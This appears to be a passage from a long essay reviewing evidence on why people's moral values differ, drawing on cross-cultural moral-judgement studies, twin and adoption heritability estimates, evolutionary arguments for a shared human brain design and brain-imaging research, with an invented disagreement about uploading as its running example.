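In the stories about intent, societies differed somewhat more than individuals did. In the stories about excuses, individual differences in harshness were more than four times as large as differences between societies, and they remained larger even when differences in how societies reacted to particular excuses were included. Part of the individual variation may come from how people use a five-point scale. The model also doesn't estimate how much people in the same society differ in the weight they give to intent, which would be the most useful figure here. Each participant heard only four of the stories about intent, too few to measure this well.

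Five years later, Barrett himself argued against a common reading of these results, that whole societies ignore people's reasons. In *Are some cultures more mind-minded in their moral judgements than others?*, Barrett and Saxe (2021) argue that people everywhere consider reasons in some situations and disregard them in others. The results support this view, because the role of intent varied about as much between offences as between societies. Barrett and Saxe also rely on the 0.64 in the table, which is more than double the 0.26, but this is weaker support. The 0.64 measures disagreement about how bad theft or poisoning is, and people could disagree about that while giving intent the same weight.

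Ethnographers' observations provide better evidence for their view. In *The causal cognition of wrong doing*, Astuti and Bloch (2015) report that people in Madagascar believe incest brings catastrophe on the community even if the couple did not know they were related. The same people sharply distinguish accident from malice when someone breaks a neighbour's bucket or kills his chicken. Americans also disregard intent at times. Barrett and Saxe report that those with no legal training think accident victims should be compensated whether or not anyone meant harm.

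Some of the cultural difference may come from beliefs about risk rather than from values. Barrett and Saxe suggest that people who depend on scarce water may consider it dangerous to put anything into a shared well. They would then condemn the accidental poisoner for taking a foolish risk, while agreeing with people in Los Angeles that reasonable mistakes are excusable. That disagreement would not support the premise that people who know the same facts still extend their values differently. To test this, researchers would have to ask participants how dangerous they thought the act was, as well as how wrong.

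### Values that people praise everywhere

The shared order of the trolley answers hints at something universal. In *Is It Good to Cooperate?*, Curry, Mullins and Whitehouse (2019) tested a much broader claim. They argue that morality is a collection of solutions to problems of cooperation, and they used game theory, the mathematics of interdependent choices, to identify seven: helping kin, helping one's group, returning favours and injuries, being brave, respecting superiors, dividing disputed goods fairly, and respecting property. The theory predicts that no culture will regard any of these as bad in itself.

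"Is It Good to Cooperate?" tested whether people everywhere approve of seven kinds of cooperative behaviour, including respect for property. It used anthropologists' descriptions of 60 societies, which an earlier project had chosen to represent all the world's regions. Three coders read paragraphs about right and wrong and recorded 962 moral judgements of the seven behaviours. All but one were favourable. The exception came from the Chuuk of Micronesia, who admired open theft because it showed that the thief was not afraid, though seven other passages about the Chuuk praised respect for property. Most of the seven values appeared in most of the societies, and about equally often in every region.

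This is strong evidence against the idea that moral codes vary without limit. But some features of the method made agreement more likely. Coders could count a mere mention of "family loyalty" or "property rights" as approval, and two of the three coders also wrote the study. On average, the records had evidence on only 4.4 of the seven values per society. The coders often disagreed at first about whether a passage expressed a moral judgement, though never about whether it was favourable or unfavourable. An anthropologist who writes that a people honours bravery may also have omitted the individuals who did not, so the study provides little evidence about disagreement within a society.

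The categories are also broad enough to cover opposite behaviour. The coders' instructions list both taking revenge for an injury and forgiving someone who apologises under reciprocity. A society that demands revenge and one that prizes forgiveness could therefore both count as valuing reciprocity. If a brain architecture supplied only values as general as these, people would still need some other basis for judging which response a new injury called for.

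People who share all seven values can still rank them differently. Curry and colleagues found 18 further passages in which the values conflicted, half of them involving conflicts between family and group. Their theory allows for people condemning one form of cooperation when it obstructs a greater one, but people can disagree about which is greater. Unfamiliar cases are likely to cause such conflicts because no custom has settled them yet. Marta and Ivo are arguing because they both believe in helping their father.

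A universal way of judging can produce disagreement. *Moral parochialism and contextual contingency across seven societies* reports that people in five small-scale societies and two large ones generally condemned a wrong less if it had happened long ago or far away, or if local authorities considered it acceptable. If people everywhere follow their own authorities in this way, then bishops who forbid uploading and a health ministry that pays for it will lead their followers to opposite conclusions. The tendency to follow authorities could be part of the shared brain architecture even though the verdicts depend on who the authorities are.

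### Is culture the cause?

The evidence so far shows that moral judgements differ between places, but places differ in more than culture. In the Moral Machine experiment, players from richer countries with stronger legal institutions were less willing to spare pedestrians who crossed illegally. Players from more unequal countries distinguished more between high- and low-status characters. Perhaps people absorb values from their society. But they may also be responding sensibly to local conditions, since crossing against the lights is less of an offence where few people obey them.

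The 42-country trolley study found that people were more willing to sacrifice someone in societies with high relational mobility, where it is easy to make new friends and leave old ones. The correlation was between 0.56 and 0.67, depending on the dilemma, and it held when the researchers controlled for national income, religiosity and individualism. The explanation remains uncertain, but a plausible one is that people have more to lose from a friend's mistrust where friends are hard to replace. In Western experiments, people mistrust anyone who would kill one person to save five.

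The study can't show whether that pressure changes people's values or only what they will admit to, though Awad and colleagues think either is possible. Iyad Rahwan, a member of the team, said in a statement from the Max Planck Institute for Human Development that it was too early to draw a clear causal link. Other correlations have not held across studies. In the Moral Machine, players from individualist countries put more weight on the number of lives saved, but Bago and colleagues found no strong association between individualism and answers to trolley dilemmas.

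In *Cross-cultural differences in resolving sacrificial dilemmas*, Jiang and Harvey (2025) asked English and Chinese participants how likely they would be to act in Switch and Footbridge, and how many people out of 100 would find the act acceptable. Both groups were more willing to flip the switch than to push the person, though the Chinese were less willing to flip it than the English. Both groups also rated the act's acceptability to others higher than their own likelihood of acting, and this gap was wider among the Chinese. Jiang and Harvey conclude that the Chinese were more influenced by what others would think. But the wider gap could equally mean that they were less influenced, since their own willingness to act was further from the level of acceptance they expected from others.

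Awad and colleagues cite research showing that acceptance of sacrifice in dilemmas like Footbridge has risen over recent decades, reaching about 45 to 60 per cent among people born after 1990. Like the change in opinion on IVF, this rise was far too fast for genetic change to explain, because the genes of a country's population change little from one generation to the next. The rise could partly reflect age, though, if people become more reluctant to sacrifice someone as they grow older.

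Comparing communities within one country removes some of the differences in law and government. Barrett and Saxe describe a study by McNamara and colleagues in Fiji, where indigenous Fijians on Yasawa judged accidental harms more harshly than Fijians of Indian descent did. The Yasawans have a norm against speculating about what others are thinking. When the experimenters prompted participants to focus on thoughts before judging, the Yasawans' judgements changed more than those of the other groups. This suggests that they were able to take thoughts into account but did not habitually do so. The two communities also differ in ancestry, religion and history, so the comparison doesn't show which of these produced the habit.

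The division of Germany comes closer to an experiment. Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln (2007), in *Good-Bye Lenin (or Not?)*, reasoned that East and West Germans shared a language, ancestry and history until 1945, when the victorious armies divided them. They then lived under different systems until 1990, and under the same national laws afterwards. If the old systems had no lasting effect on values, people in similar economic circumstances should have given similar answers after reunification.

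Surveys in 1997 and 2002 asked Germans whether the state or private individuals should provide for people in situations such as unemployment, illness and old age. East Germans favoured the state more than West Germans did, even after Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln allowed for differences in economic circumstances. The difference was largest among older East Germans, who had lived under communism longest, as one would expect if the system had shaped their values. The gap was narrowing, and the researchers calculated that it would close in one to two generations. Mass unemployment was new to most East Germans, because the communist state had guaranteed jobs. Their answers are therefore an example of value extrapolation, although mass unemployment is a much less exotic case than uploading.

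Becker, Mergele and Woessmann (2020), in *The Separation and Reunification of Germany*, showed, however, that the regions that became East and West Germany already differed socially and economically before the Second World War, and that the war and the occupying forces affected them differently. About a fifth of the East's population then left for the West before the Berlin Wall went up in 1961. If those who left favoured private enterprise more than those who stayed, average opinion in the East would have shifted towards a larger role for the state without anyone changing their mind. Some of the gap that Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln measured may therefore predate communism or result from migration. Earlier differences and migration don't so easily explain why the gap later narrowed.

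Studies of immigrants' children compare people who live under the same institutions but whose families came from different countries. In *Culture*, Fernández and Fogli (2009) studied the US-born daughters of immigrants. Those whose parents came from countries where more women worked were more likely to work themselves, and those whose parents came from countries with larger families had more children. All of these women faced American laws and labour markets, so current conditions in the ancestral country could hardly have affected them directly. In *Culture, Context, and the Taste for Redistribution*, Luttmer and Singhal (2011) found a similar pattern in Europe, where immigrants from countries whose people strongly favoured redistributing income tended to favour it too, as did their children.

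Children of immigrants inherit their parents' genes as well as their customs, and emigrants are seldom typical of the country they leave. Families may also settle among others from the same country, so their children grow up with different schools, neighbours and job prospects despite living under the same national laws. Studies of these children can't separate the influence of a national culture from that of a particular home. Researchers study the influence of the home with twins and adopted children instead.

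The German and immigrant studies have different weaknesses, so each helps answer objections to the other. Inherited differences might explain the immigrant results but are less likely to explain the results for two groups of Germans. Present-day national laws can't explain either result. Together, the studies make a good case that the society where people or their parents grew up has some lasting effect on their values. That effect may still be small compared with the disagreement among individuals. Luttmer and Singhal estimated that an immigrant's birth country influenced support for redistribution about as much as household income did, and people with the same income disagree a great deal about redistribution.

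## What do twins and adoptees show about genes and upbringing?

If Marta and her mother both approve of uploading, Marta may have learned the view from her mother or inherited a temperament that makes it appealing. Researchers can estimate the two influences separately by comparing identical twins with fraternal twins, or adopted children with biological children.

### How the twin method works

Identical twins develop from a single fertilised egg and have practically the same DNA. Fraternal twins develop from two eggs and, like any siblings, share on average half of the genetic variants that differ between people. Both kinds usually grow up in one home at the same time. If genes don't affect an opinion, identical twins should be no more alike in it than fraternal twins. The more genes matter, the more alike identical twins should be compared with fraternal twins.

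Researchers measure likeness with a correlation, which is 0 when one twin's answer gives no clue to the other's and 1 when the two match perfectly. They then divide the differences between people in a population into shares that add up to 1:

- **Heritability** (*A*, which here has nothing to do with architecture) is the share that goes with genetic differences.
- **Shared environment** (*C*) covers influences that make siblings raised together alike, such as the parental home.
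- **Non-shared environment** (*E*) is everything that makes identical twins raised together differ, from separate friends to a carelessly ticked box.

Identical twins have all their genes and their shared environment in common, so their correlation, *r*MZ, equals *A* + *C*. Fraternal twins have only half the genetic part in common, so theirs, *r*DZ, equals *A*/2 + *C*. (The letters stand for monozygotic and dizygotic.) Solving for the shares gives:

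*A* = 2(*r*MZ − *r*DZ)

*C* = 2*r*DZ − *r*MZ

*E* = 1 − *r*MZ

In an invented example, identical twins' opinions of uploading correlate at 0.60 and fraternal twins' at 0.40, so *A* is 0.40, *C* is 0.20 and *E* is 0.40. These figures describe differences across a population, so they don't mean that 40 per cent of Marta's own opinion comes from her genes.

Identical twins whose leanings correlate at 0.60 can still disagree often. Suppose that people's leanings for or against uploading follow a bell curve, and that everyone above the midpoint says yes. Two people whose leanings correlate at *r* will then give the same answer with probability 1/2 + arcsin(*r*)/π. This is about 70 per cent for the identical twins in the example, 63 per cent for the fraternal twins, and 50 per cent for strangers.

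### Twins' moral and political opinions

In *Are Political Orientations Genetically Transmitted?*, Alford, Funk and Hibbing (2005) applied these formulas to twins from a Virginia birth registry and volunteers from an American association of retired people. The twins read 28 short phrases, such as "death penalty", and answered yes, no or uncertain. About 2,650 identical pairs and 1,750 fraternal pairs answered a typical item. Alford and colleagues left out opposite-sex pairs because any difference between men's and women's answers would have made fraternal twins look less alike than they are.

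The last column of the table, calculated with the agreement formula, shows how often identical twins would agree if the public were evenly divided.

| Item | Identical twins' correlation | Fraternal twins' correlation | *A* | *C* | *E* | Identical twins agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| School prayer | 0.66 | 0.46 | 0.41 | 0.25 | 0.34 | 73% |
| Abortion | 0.64 | 0.52 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.36 | 72% |
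| Death penalty | 0.56 | 0.40 | 0.32 | 0.24 | 0.44 | 69% |
| Nuclear power | 0.42 | 0.29 | 0.26 | 0.16 | 0.58 | 64% |
| Pacifism | 0.34 | 0.15 | 0.38 | −0.04 | 0.66 | 61% |
| Average of all 28 items | 0.47 | 0.31 | 0.32 | 0.16 | 0.53 | 66% |

(A true share can't be negative. The −0.04 for pacifism reflects sampling error, or genetic effects that don't simply add up as the formulas assume.)

On average, genetic differences account for about a third of the disagreement, the shared environment for a sixth and the non-shared environment for half. At the average correlations, fraternal twins would agree 60 per cent of the time and identical twins 66 per cent. Two people with the same genes and home are therefore only about a third of the way from chance to complete agreement.

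The twins' shared environment accounted for 0.41 of the variation in party membership, more than for any of the 28 opinions, while heritability was only 0.14. But when the same twins said whether they approved of Republicans and Democrats, heritability was 0.31 and the shared environment accounted for 0.17, much like the figures for other opinions. Alford and colleagues compare this with earlier findings on religion, where parents largely determine which church their children belong to, but genes influence how devout the children become more than parents' views do. The gap between more and less religious Americans in the polls on brain chips may therefore be partly genetic.

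Across 12 comparable items, heritability averaged 0.31 among twins in Australia and 0.32 among twins in Virginia. Estimates for individual items varied much more, so a figure for one opinion in one country is a poor guide to its heritability elsewhere. The heritability of attitudes to socialism was 0.35 in Virginia and 0.14 in Australia. For immigration it was 0.32 and 0.07, although the Australian question specified non-white immigration. For legalised abortion, it was 0.10 among Australian men and 0.42 among Australian women.

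A smaller survey covered opinions closer to Marta and Ivo's dispute. Olson et al. (2001), in *The heritability of attitudes*, asked 195 identical and 141 fraternal twin pairs 30 questions and sorted the answers into nine groups, six of which were significantly heritable. According to Scientific American's *Genes May Hold Sway over Opinions*, opinions on unrestricted abortion and on the death penalty for murder were among those most closely linked to genes. The essay *Beware Heritable Beliefs* reports that genetic differences explained 66 per cent of the variation in the group of answers about voluntary euthanasia, abortion, birth control and organised religion.

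That is far more than the 25 per cent for abortion in Virginia. Part of the gap is expected, because combining several questions cancels some of the noise in each. But the formula for *A* doubles the difference between two correlations, which also doubles the sampling error. With only 336 pairs, an estimate like this has a margin of error of roughly 35 percentage points either way. The Virginia survey is large enough to give much more precise estimates, though only for its own population.

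*Genes, Culture and Conservatism* (Schwabe, Jonker and van den Berg, 2015) reports a 2014 analysis by Hatemi and colleagues, which pooled samples of more than 12,000 twin pairs from five democracies to give a steadier average. On average across the questionnaires, genes accounted for 40 per cent of the differences in political ideology, the shared environment for 18 per cent and the non-shared environment for 42 per cent. Hatemi's team also searched the genome for variants linked to ideology and found none that passed the usual statistical threshold. If genes influence ideology, they probably do so through a great many variants with tiny effects, so a few variants would not be enough to predict a person's politics.

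Most of these opinions concern familiar disputes. The closest item to a new technology in the Virginia survey was nuclear power, and identical twins were less alike on it than on abortion or school prayer. Individual experience may have more influence on opinions about unfamiliar technologies, or the twins may have differed because many had no firm opinion of nuclear power. A reanalysis by Schwabe and colleagues supports the second explanation. They found that only some of the survey's 28 items separated liberals from conservatives well. The rest, including nuclear power, mainly separated people who answered yes or no from people who were uncertain. A twin survey about embryo editing would probably have the same problem, since many people are unsure what they think of it.

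### Do identical twins just lead more similar lives?

The formulas assume that identical twins' environments are no more alike than fraternal twins' in any way that affects their opinions. Parents may break this assumption by dressing identical twins alike, sending them to the same clubs or expecting them to agree. Even a small violation can noticeably change the estimates. Suppose, in the invented example, that more similar treatment produced 0.05 of the identical twins' correlation of 0.60. Removing that 0.05 would lower *A* from 0.40 to 0.30 and raise *C* from 0.20 to 0.25.

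*Twin Studies of Political Behavior*, a reply to Alford and colleagues, argues that molecular genetics has largely superseded the twin method, partly because of the assumptions the method needs. One is that identical twins are not more alike in their politics merely because their environments are more alike. Alford and colleagues had already offered evidence for this assumption. Parents often mistake fraternal twins for identical ones, but among pairs whose parents believed they were identical, those who really were identical resembled each other more. Twins who saw each other more often also did not have more similar attitudes. Smith, Alford and colleagues (2012) later used new data to test whether environment alone could explain why twins have similar ideologies, and found little support for this. The test was not independent, since several of the researchers had worked on the original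 study.

The low heritability of party membership is also hard to reconcile with a general bias. If being treated alike made identical twins agree more than fraternal twins about everything, it should have made them agree more about which party to join. A critic could still answer that families expect the whole household to share a party, and so press fraternal twins just as hard as identical twins to agree.

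Twins who grew up in different homes provide a more direct check, because a shared upbringing can't have made them alike. Schwabe and colleagues report a heritability of 0.56 for conservatism in a Minnesota study of such twins, higher than most estimates from twins raised together. Alford and colleagues report that identical twins raised together are often less alike in behaviour than those raised apart, perhaps because they try to establish separate identities. However, separated twins are rare, and identical twins still look alike when raised apart. If attractive people get better treatment from strangers and this affects their politics, twin researchers will count the effect as genetic even though it did not begin in the brain.

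Genes can influence opinions indirectly, so heritability doesn't show that anyone is born with an opinion. A girl whose genes make reading easy may choose bookish friends and take up their politics, and the resulting similarity to her twin will count under *A*. Edwards, Giannelis and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting political beliefs with polygenic scores for cognitive performance and educational attainment*, note that intelligence is correlated with a range of left-wing and liberal beliefs, and that it might alter beliefs directly or be linked to them through people's circumstances. Disgust may be another route. Conservatives tend to have stronger disgust reactions, according to research cited by Schwabe and colleagues, and people who are easily disgusted also condemn uploading more. If genes affect how disgusted Ivo feels, they could influence his answer to the clinic without containing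 anything about uploading.

Schwabe and colleagues also tested whether genes change how strongly people respond to their surroundings. In their main model, individual experience mattered more for people with a genetic leaning towards conservatism. When they instead added up each person's answers, that effect disappeared, and a similar one for the shared environment reversed. Genes and experience surely interact, but we can't tell how from these data.

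### What the parental home contributes

In the Virginia survey, the shared environment mattered more than genes for only four of 28 items: abortion, gay rights, unmarried couples living together, and liberals. The first three are moral controversies over sex and reproduction, which are closer to embryo editing than property tax is. Taken at face value, the figures suggest that the home influences opinions of this kind more than political opinions in general.

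But the twin method can overstate the home's influence when people marry those who agree with them. The formulas assume that fraternal twins share half of the relevant genetic variants. If like-minded parents pass on similar variants, their fraternal twins will share more than half, and the formulas will attribute the resulting extra likeness to the home. If fraternal twins in the invented example share 60 per cent of the relevant variants, *A* is (0.60 − 0.40)/(1 − 0.60), or 0.50 instead of 0.40, and *C* is 0.10 instead of 0.20.

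Spouses resemble each other strongly in their opinions. In Virginia their answers correlated at 0.41 on average, and at 0.64 for school prayer. *Comparing the biological and cultural inheritance of personality and social attitudes* (1999) also reports a substantial tendency to choose mates with similar attitudes, but almost no tendency to choose mates with similar personalities. Some of the spouses' agreement may have come from persuading each other after they married. To test this, Alford and colleagues took the likeness between parents into account. Persuasion should have affected both kinds of twins equally, but the correlation between twins fell only for fraternal pairs. The heritability of the whole 28-item index rose from 0.43 to 0.53, and the share attributed to the home halved, from 0.22 to 0.11. Only 304 pairs had the necessary data on both parents, so the direction of the correction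 is more reliable than its size.

The influence of genes also depends on age. Schwabe and colleagues describe a 1997 study by Eaves and colleagues of twins aged 9 to 75. Before 20, differences in conservatism reflected age and environment, with no sign of genetic influence. After 20, identical twins became noticeably more alike than fraternal twins. A likely explanation is that young people adopt their family's views while they live at home, then leave and choose friends, work and arguments that suit their temperament. On that account, Ivo decided to join a church, at twenty, at about the age when his genes would begin to influence his opinions.

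Political scientists had already found that children's agreement with their parents did not depend on how close they felt to them, how often the family discussed politics or how strict the household was. This is easier to explain if much of the agreement comes from genes than if parents pass on their opinions by teaching them. Party identification, for which the home's estimated influence in twin studies is largest, was more sensitive to family arrangements.

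Adoption separates genes from upbringing without any assumption about twins. Adoptive parents and their children are not genetically related, so if the children grow up to agree with their parents, the home is the likely reason. Biological children can agree with their parents because of genes, upbringing or both, and researchers can estimate the genetic part from the difference between the two kinds of family. Willoughby and colleagues made this comparison in *Parent Contributions to the Development of Political Attitudes*, using 394 adoptive and biological families whose children were over 30, well past the age when they might just repeat what they heard at home. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *New Research in Psychological Science*, the study's seven scales measured political orientation, authoritarianism, egalitarianism, retribution, religiousness, social liberalism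 and economic liberalism.

For most of the scales, both parents had influenced their children through genes and in other ways. The home evidently still has an effect in adulthood, though some twin estimates near zero might suggest otherwise. The home's effect was largest for political orientation and egalitarianism, while the genetic effects were largest for religiousness and social liberalism.

The result for social liberalism seems to conflict with the Virginia figures, in which the home mattered more than genes for attitudes to abortion and gay rights. Marriage between like-minded people could explain much of the conflict, because it makes genetic likeness look like the influence of the home in twin studies. Twins raised together also share schools, neighbours and each other's company, none of which counts as parental influence in an adoption study. Adoption studies could understate how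 much a bad home matters, because agencies screen adoptive parents and rarely place children in the worst homes.

### Why identical twins disagree

Identical twins raised together share their genes, parents, birthday and native culture, but still differ widely in their opinions. If the disagreement is real, neither genes nor the home can explain it, so it must come from separate experiences, separate reflection or chance events in brain development.

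Some of the apparent disagreement between twins is measurement error. *Justice sensitivity is undergirded by separate heritable motivations*, a study of Norwegian twins, points out that the non-shared environment includes such error as well as individual experience. A twin who misreads a question, or answers in a bad mood, will appear to disagree with her sister. When Alford and colleagues combined all 28 answers into one index, many of these errors cancelled out, and the share of variation attributed to the non-shared environment fell from an average of 0.53 for single answers to 0.35 for the index.

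Further error may remain in that 0.35. Schwabe and colleagues calculated how consistently the 28 items measured a single trait and got a reliability of 0.71. The remaining 0.29 of the differences between people isn't all error, because the items cover several subjects. Someone can consistently oppose both abortion and the death penalty, and the calculation treats part of this as inconsistency. If the 0.29 were all error, lasting disagreement between identical twins would nearly disappear. The non-shared share of lasting opinions is therefore probably below 0.35, but the survey can't show by how much. To find out, researchers would have to ask the same twins the same questions again years later and count only the disagreements that persisted.

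Questionnaires on general moral concerns have a related problem, because one score can combine distinct concerns. The Moral Foundations Questionnaire was meant to measure concern about care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. In *Remapping the foundations of morality*, Zakharin and Bates (2021) found that five categories fitted the answers poorly in samples totalling 11,496 people. They arrived at seven, with loyalty to one's clan separate from loyalty to one's country. If genes affected one of those loyalties and upbringing the other, a twin study that used the old loyalty score would produce an estimate that was accurate for neither.

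Even if identical twins' lasting opinions were much closer than their answers suggest, people in general would disagree just as much, but more of their disagreement would be associated with genes or homes and less with separate experience. Premise 3 requires only that people who know the same facts have lasting disagreements, whether genes or experience cause them. Twin surveys alone don't establish this, because they seldom check what the twins know. Two sisters who disagree about nuclear power, for example, may have read different things about the risk of an accident.

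### Does upbringing matter more than neural design?

Twin studies can't show whether values come from upbringing or from the design of the brain, because all the twins have the same basic design, and heritability measures only how much of the variation between people is associated with genetic differences. For most political opinions, the parental home accounts for less of the disagreement among adults than either genes or the non-shared environment does, even before any correction for like-minded parents. Party membership is a clear exception, and abortion may be another.

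Upbringing in a wider sense includes a whole society's language, laws and customs, and researchers can learn little about their effects from a sample drawn from one country. Everyone in the Virginia survey lived in the United States, so American culture could not have caused much of the difference between one pair of twins and another. If researchers pooled two societies with different average opinions, both kinds of twins would look more alike relative to the whole sample, and the share of variation attributed to the shared environment would grow. Suppose the invented figures for uploading held in each of two equally large countries, and the countries' average opinions differed by one standard deviation (a measure of the typical spread of opinion within a country). In the pooled sample, *C* would rise from 0.20 to 0.36, while *A* and *E* would each fall from 0.40 to 0.32, although nobody's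 genes, home or opinion had changed.

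## What does a shared brain architecture contribute to values?

Researchers need other kinds of evidence to find out what the design of the human brain contributes to values. Evolutionary theory gives a reason to expect that all healthy people share this design, and brain scans show how closely they do. Studies of patients with brain damage show what can happen to moral judgement when part of the brain stops working.

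### Why healthy people share their mental machinery

The claim that all healthy people have the same basic mental machinery is premise 1 of the argument from human disagreement. Yudkowsky (2008), in *The Psychological Unity of Humankind*, defends it by reasoning about how sexual species evolve:

1. The brain contains complex adaptations, which are features that need many genes working together.
2. Such features evolve one gene at a time. If gene B helps only those who also have gene A, natural selection hardly favours B until most of the population has A.
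3. Once nearly everyone has A and B, a gene C that depends on both can spread, and so on. The early genes then become hard to replace, because changing them would break the later ones.
4. By the time a feature depends on dozens of genes, every member of the species has some version of it, apart from a few in whom a single mutation has disabled it.
5. The machinery for emotion and planning is complex in this sense, so healthy people all have it.

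To see why step 2 matters, suppose a feature needs six genes, each present in a tenth of the population. Only one person in a million has all six, and that person's children inherit about half of them. In Yudkowsky's comparison, one bird may have slightly smoother feathers than another, but both have wings.

The argument is much stronger for long chains of genes than for short ones. A commenter on the essay pointed out that gene B, which helps only people who also have gene A, can spread when just a fifth of the population has A, provided that B does no harm without it. If B gives people who have both genes 5 per cent more children, its average advantage is 1 per cent, which is easily enough for natural selection to favour it. In the six-gene example, only one in 100,000 people with the sixth gene has the other five, so the same 5 per cent benefit gives an average advantage of 0.00005 per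 cent. In a breeding population of 10,000, a common estimate for early humans, chance outweighs any advantage much below 0.005 per cent. People could therefore differ in mental traits that depend on two or three interacting genes, but they are unlikely to differ in whether they have the machinery for fear.

Yudkowsky allows one exception to his rule, the difference between the sexes, since neither sex can drive the other to extinction. Biologists know of others, such as the ruff, a wading bird whose males come in three types: some defend territories, some display alongside a territory-holder, and some look like females. They differ because a stretch of chromosome flipped around long ago and now passes from parent to chick as a block, so sexual reproduction doesn't scramble the hundred or so genes in it. Nobody has found a block of genes that produces such distinct types of human temperament.

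People can have all the same brain parts with different settings, and this matters more for values. Kaj Sotala's *The Psychological Diversity of Mankind* (2010) summarises a book by Gregory Cochran and Henry Harpending, who accept that humans have probably had too little time in the past 50,000 years to evolve new complex adaptations, but argue that minor changes can spread fast and have large effects. Some 7,000 to 8,000 years ago, nobody in central and northern Europe had the gene variant that lets adults digest milk, and about 80 per cent of people there have it now. Infants everywhere can digest milk, and the variant only keeps that ability switched on, so no new organ was necessary. A Russian scientist bred friendly foxes from wild ones in forty years, far too short a time for new brain regions to evolve. The book's claims about mental differences between human populations are highly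 contested, but the argument here doesn't depend on them. It only requires that Marta and Ivo differ, as siblings do, in how readily they feel fear or disgust.

Yudkowsky argues that Einstein must have had nearly the same brain design as a village idiot, with small adjustments that were perhaps a lucky combination of fairly common gene variants. If one design can produce both, it leaves open much of what a person will think about physics, and there is no obvious reason it should leave open less of what they will think about uploading. Z. M. Davis, an early commenter, thought that whatever all people have in common is irrelevant to their moral disputes. Davis reasoned that no human could hold a moral view that was really contrary to human nature, so nobody can refute an opponent by appealing to human nature. Davis expected the essay to prepare for an argument that humans share a more or less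 objective morality, but Yudkowsky answered that this was not its purpose.

Anthropologists' lists of human universals, which Yudkowsky offers as confirmation, are also weaker evidence than they look. He cites the claim that people in every known culture show joy, sadness, fear, disgust, anger and surprise with the same facial expressions. But in 2016, Carlos Crivelli and colleagues reported that Trobriand Islanders in Papua New Guinea saw the wide-eyed, gasping face that Westerners associate with fear as a threat. A trait can also be universal without being part of the brain's design. The philosopher Daniel Dennett gives the example that hunters everywhere throw spears pointed end first, which nobody would explain by a gene for spear-throwing. People in every society start life helpless, depend on others and eventually die, so the seven kinds of cooperation that people seem to praise everywhere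 could be sensible responses to those circumstances, innate, or both.

### How alike are human brains?

Brain scans show that people's brains share a basic layout but differ in the details. In 2016 Matthew Glasser and colleagues used scans of 210 healthy young adults to map 180 areas in each half of the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer. Nearly everyone had the same areas, but in about one person in ten, an area involved in language lay in an unusual position or was split in two. Areas also vary in size. The primary visual cortex, where signals from the eyes first reach the cortex, is two to three times as large in some healthy people as in others.

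Patterns of brain connectivity are distinctive enough to identify people. In 2015 Emily Finn and colleagues recorded which brain regions' activity rose and fell together in 126 people at rest. They used each person's pattern to identify that person's scan from another day, and were right more than 90 per cent of the time. The editorial *An emerging field with bright prospects* (2023), on the neuroscience of personality, quotes a journal board member as saying that "no two brains are identical", but adds that researchers have generally neglected systematic differences between individuals.

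All of these are differences in individual parameters, since the same areas are present but their sizes, positions and connections vary. They are consistent with premise 1, and they leave Marta and Ivo plenty of room to differ if such differences have much to do with what people think and do.

Evidence linking differences between people's brains to differences in their psychology has been surprisingly hard to obtain. Many researchers have run brain-wide association studies, which look for links between people's brain scans and their mental abilities or psychiatric symptoms. Marek, Tervo-Clemmens and colleagues argued in *Reproducible brain-wide association studies require thousands of individuals* (2022) that most such studies had been far too small.

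The need for thousands of participants implies that the links between single features of the brain and traits are weak. Researchers often test tens or hundreds of thousands of points in the brain one by one, so they must set a strict threshold to avoid being misled by chance. With 100,000 tests and a standard correction, they need fewer than 400 people to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a correlation of 0.3 between one point and a trait. They need about 3,400 to detect a correlation of 0.1, which accounts for only 1 per cent of the differences between people. If studies need thousands of participants, a typical single feature of the brain probably accounts for about that much or less.

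Spisak, Bingel and Wager (2023) replied in *Multivariate BWAS can be replicable with moderate sample sizes* that models combining signals from across the brain can give reproducible results without thousands of participants. Kang, Seidlitz and colleagues (2024) found in *Study design features increase replicability in brain-wide association studies* that better study design also helps. Researchers still disagree about how much larger the studies need to be, partly because the usual way of estimating replicability can be biased, as Burns, Fracasso and Rousselet (2025) point out in *Bias in data-driven replicability analysis of univariate brain-wide association studies*.

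Political opinion is an example closer to values. In 2011 Ryota Kanai and colleagues scanned 90 young adults in London. More conservative participants tended to have a larger right amygdala, a structure involved in fear and other emotions, and more liberal ones tended to have more grey matter in the anterior cingulate cortex, which is involved in handling conflicting information. The finding became famous as evidence that liberals and conservatives have different brains. In 2024 Diamantis Petropoulos Petalas and colleagues published a replication with 928 Dutch participants. They had registered their methods in advance so that they couldn't adjust them to suit the results. They found no link with the anterior cingulate cortex. Conservatives did have slightly larger amygdalas, but the correlation was only about a third as strong as in London. Amygdala size therefore accounted for about a ninth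 as much of the variation in politics as the first study suggested, because the share of variation explained is the square of the correlation.

Even this small link doesn't show that the amygdala influences politics. London taxi drivers' brains change measurably as they memorise the city's streets, so years of political anger or worry might conceivably enlarge an amygdala. The weakness of all these links also isn't evidence that values come from outside the brain. Each point in a scan averages over tens of thousands of neurons or more, whereas Marta's opinion of the clinic presumably depends on the strengths of particular connections, which no scan of a living person can measure.

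### What a constant can't explain

The philosopher Ned Block used the number of fingers people have to show how misleading studies of variation can be. Genes build the hand, and almost everyone is born with ten fingers. Most people who have fewer lost them in accidents, so genes account for little of the variation in finger number. This doesn't mean that genes contribute little to having fingers. Nearly everyone has the same finger-building genes, so those genes can't account for many of the differences between people, however essential they are.

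Measuring how much people differ doesn't show how much their shared brain architecture contributes to their values. Suppose the architecture adds 50 points to everyone's concern for strangers, and individual parameters add between −5 and 5. People's concern will then range from 45 to 55, and the parameters will account for all of the variation. If the architecture contributed nothing, concern would range from −5 to 5, and the parameters would still account for all of the variation. A researcher who measured only the variation would get the same result in both cases, even though people care a great deal about strangers in the first case and are indifferent on average in the second.

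The average would distinguish the cases, but it wouldn't show where the 50 points came from. If all children have someone to look after them, the constant part could come from that care instead of the brain's design. Polls, cross-cultural studies and twin studies can't show which it is, since all their participants have a human brain and nearly all had a human childhood.

Disagreement between people shows that a shared architecture is not sufficient to determine how they extend their values. The architecture may still be necessary for extending values in a way that humans would recognise as decent. To find out whether it is, researchers have to compare minds that have the architecture with minds that lack all or part of it.

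### When part of the machinery fails

The ventromedial prefrontal cortex, behind the forehead and above the eyes, helps connect decisions with emotions. In 2007 Michael Koenigs and colleagues gave the same moral dilemmas to six adults with damage to this region on both sides of the brain, twelve people with brain damage elsewhere, and twelve with no brain damage.

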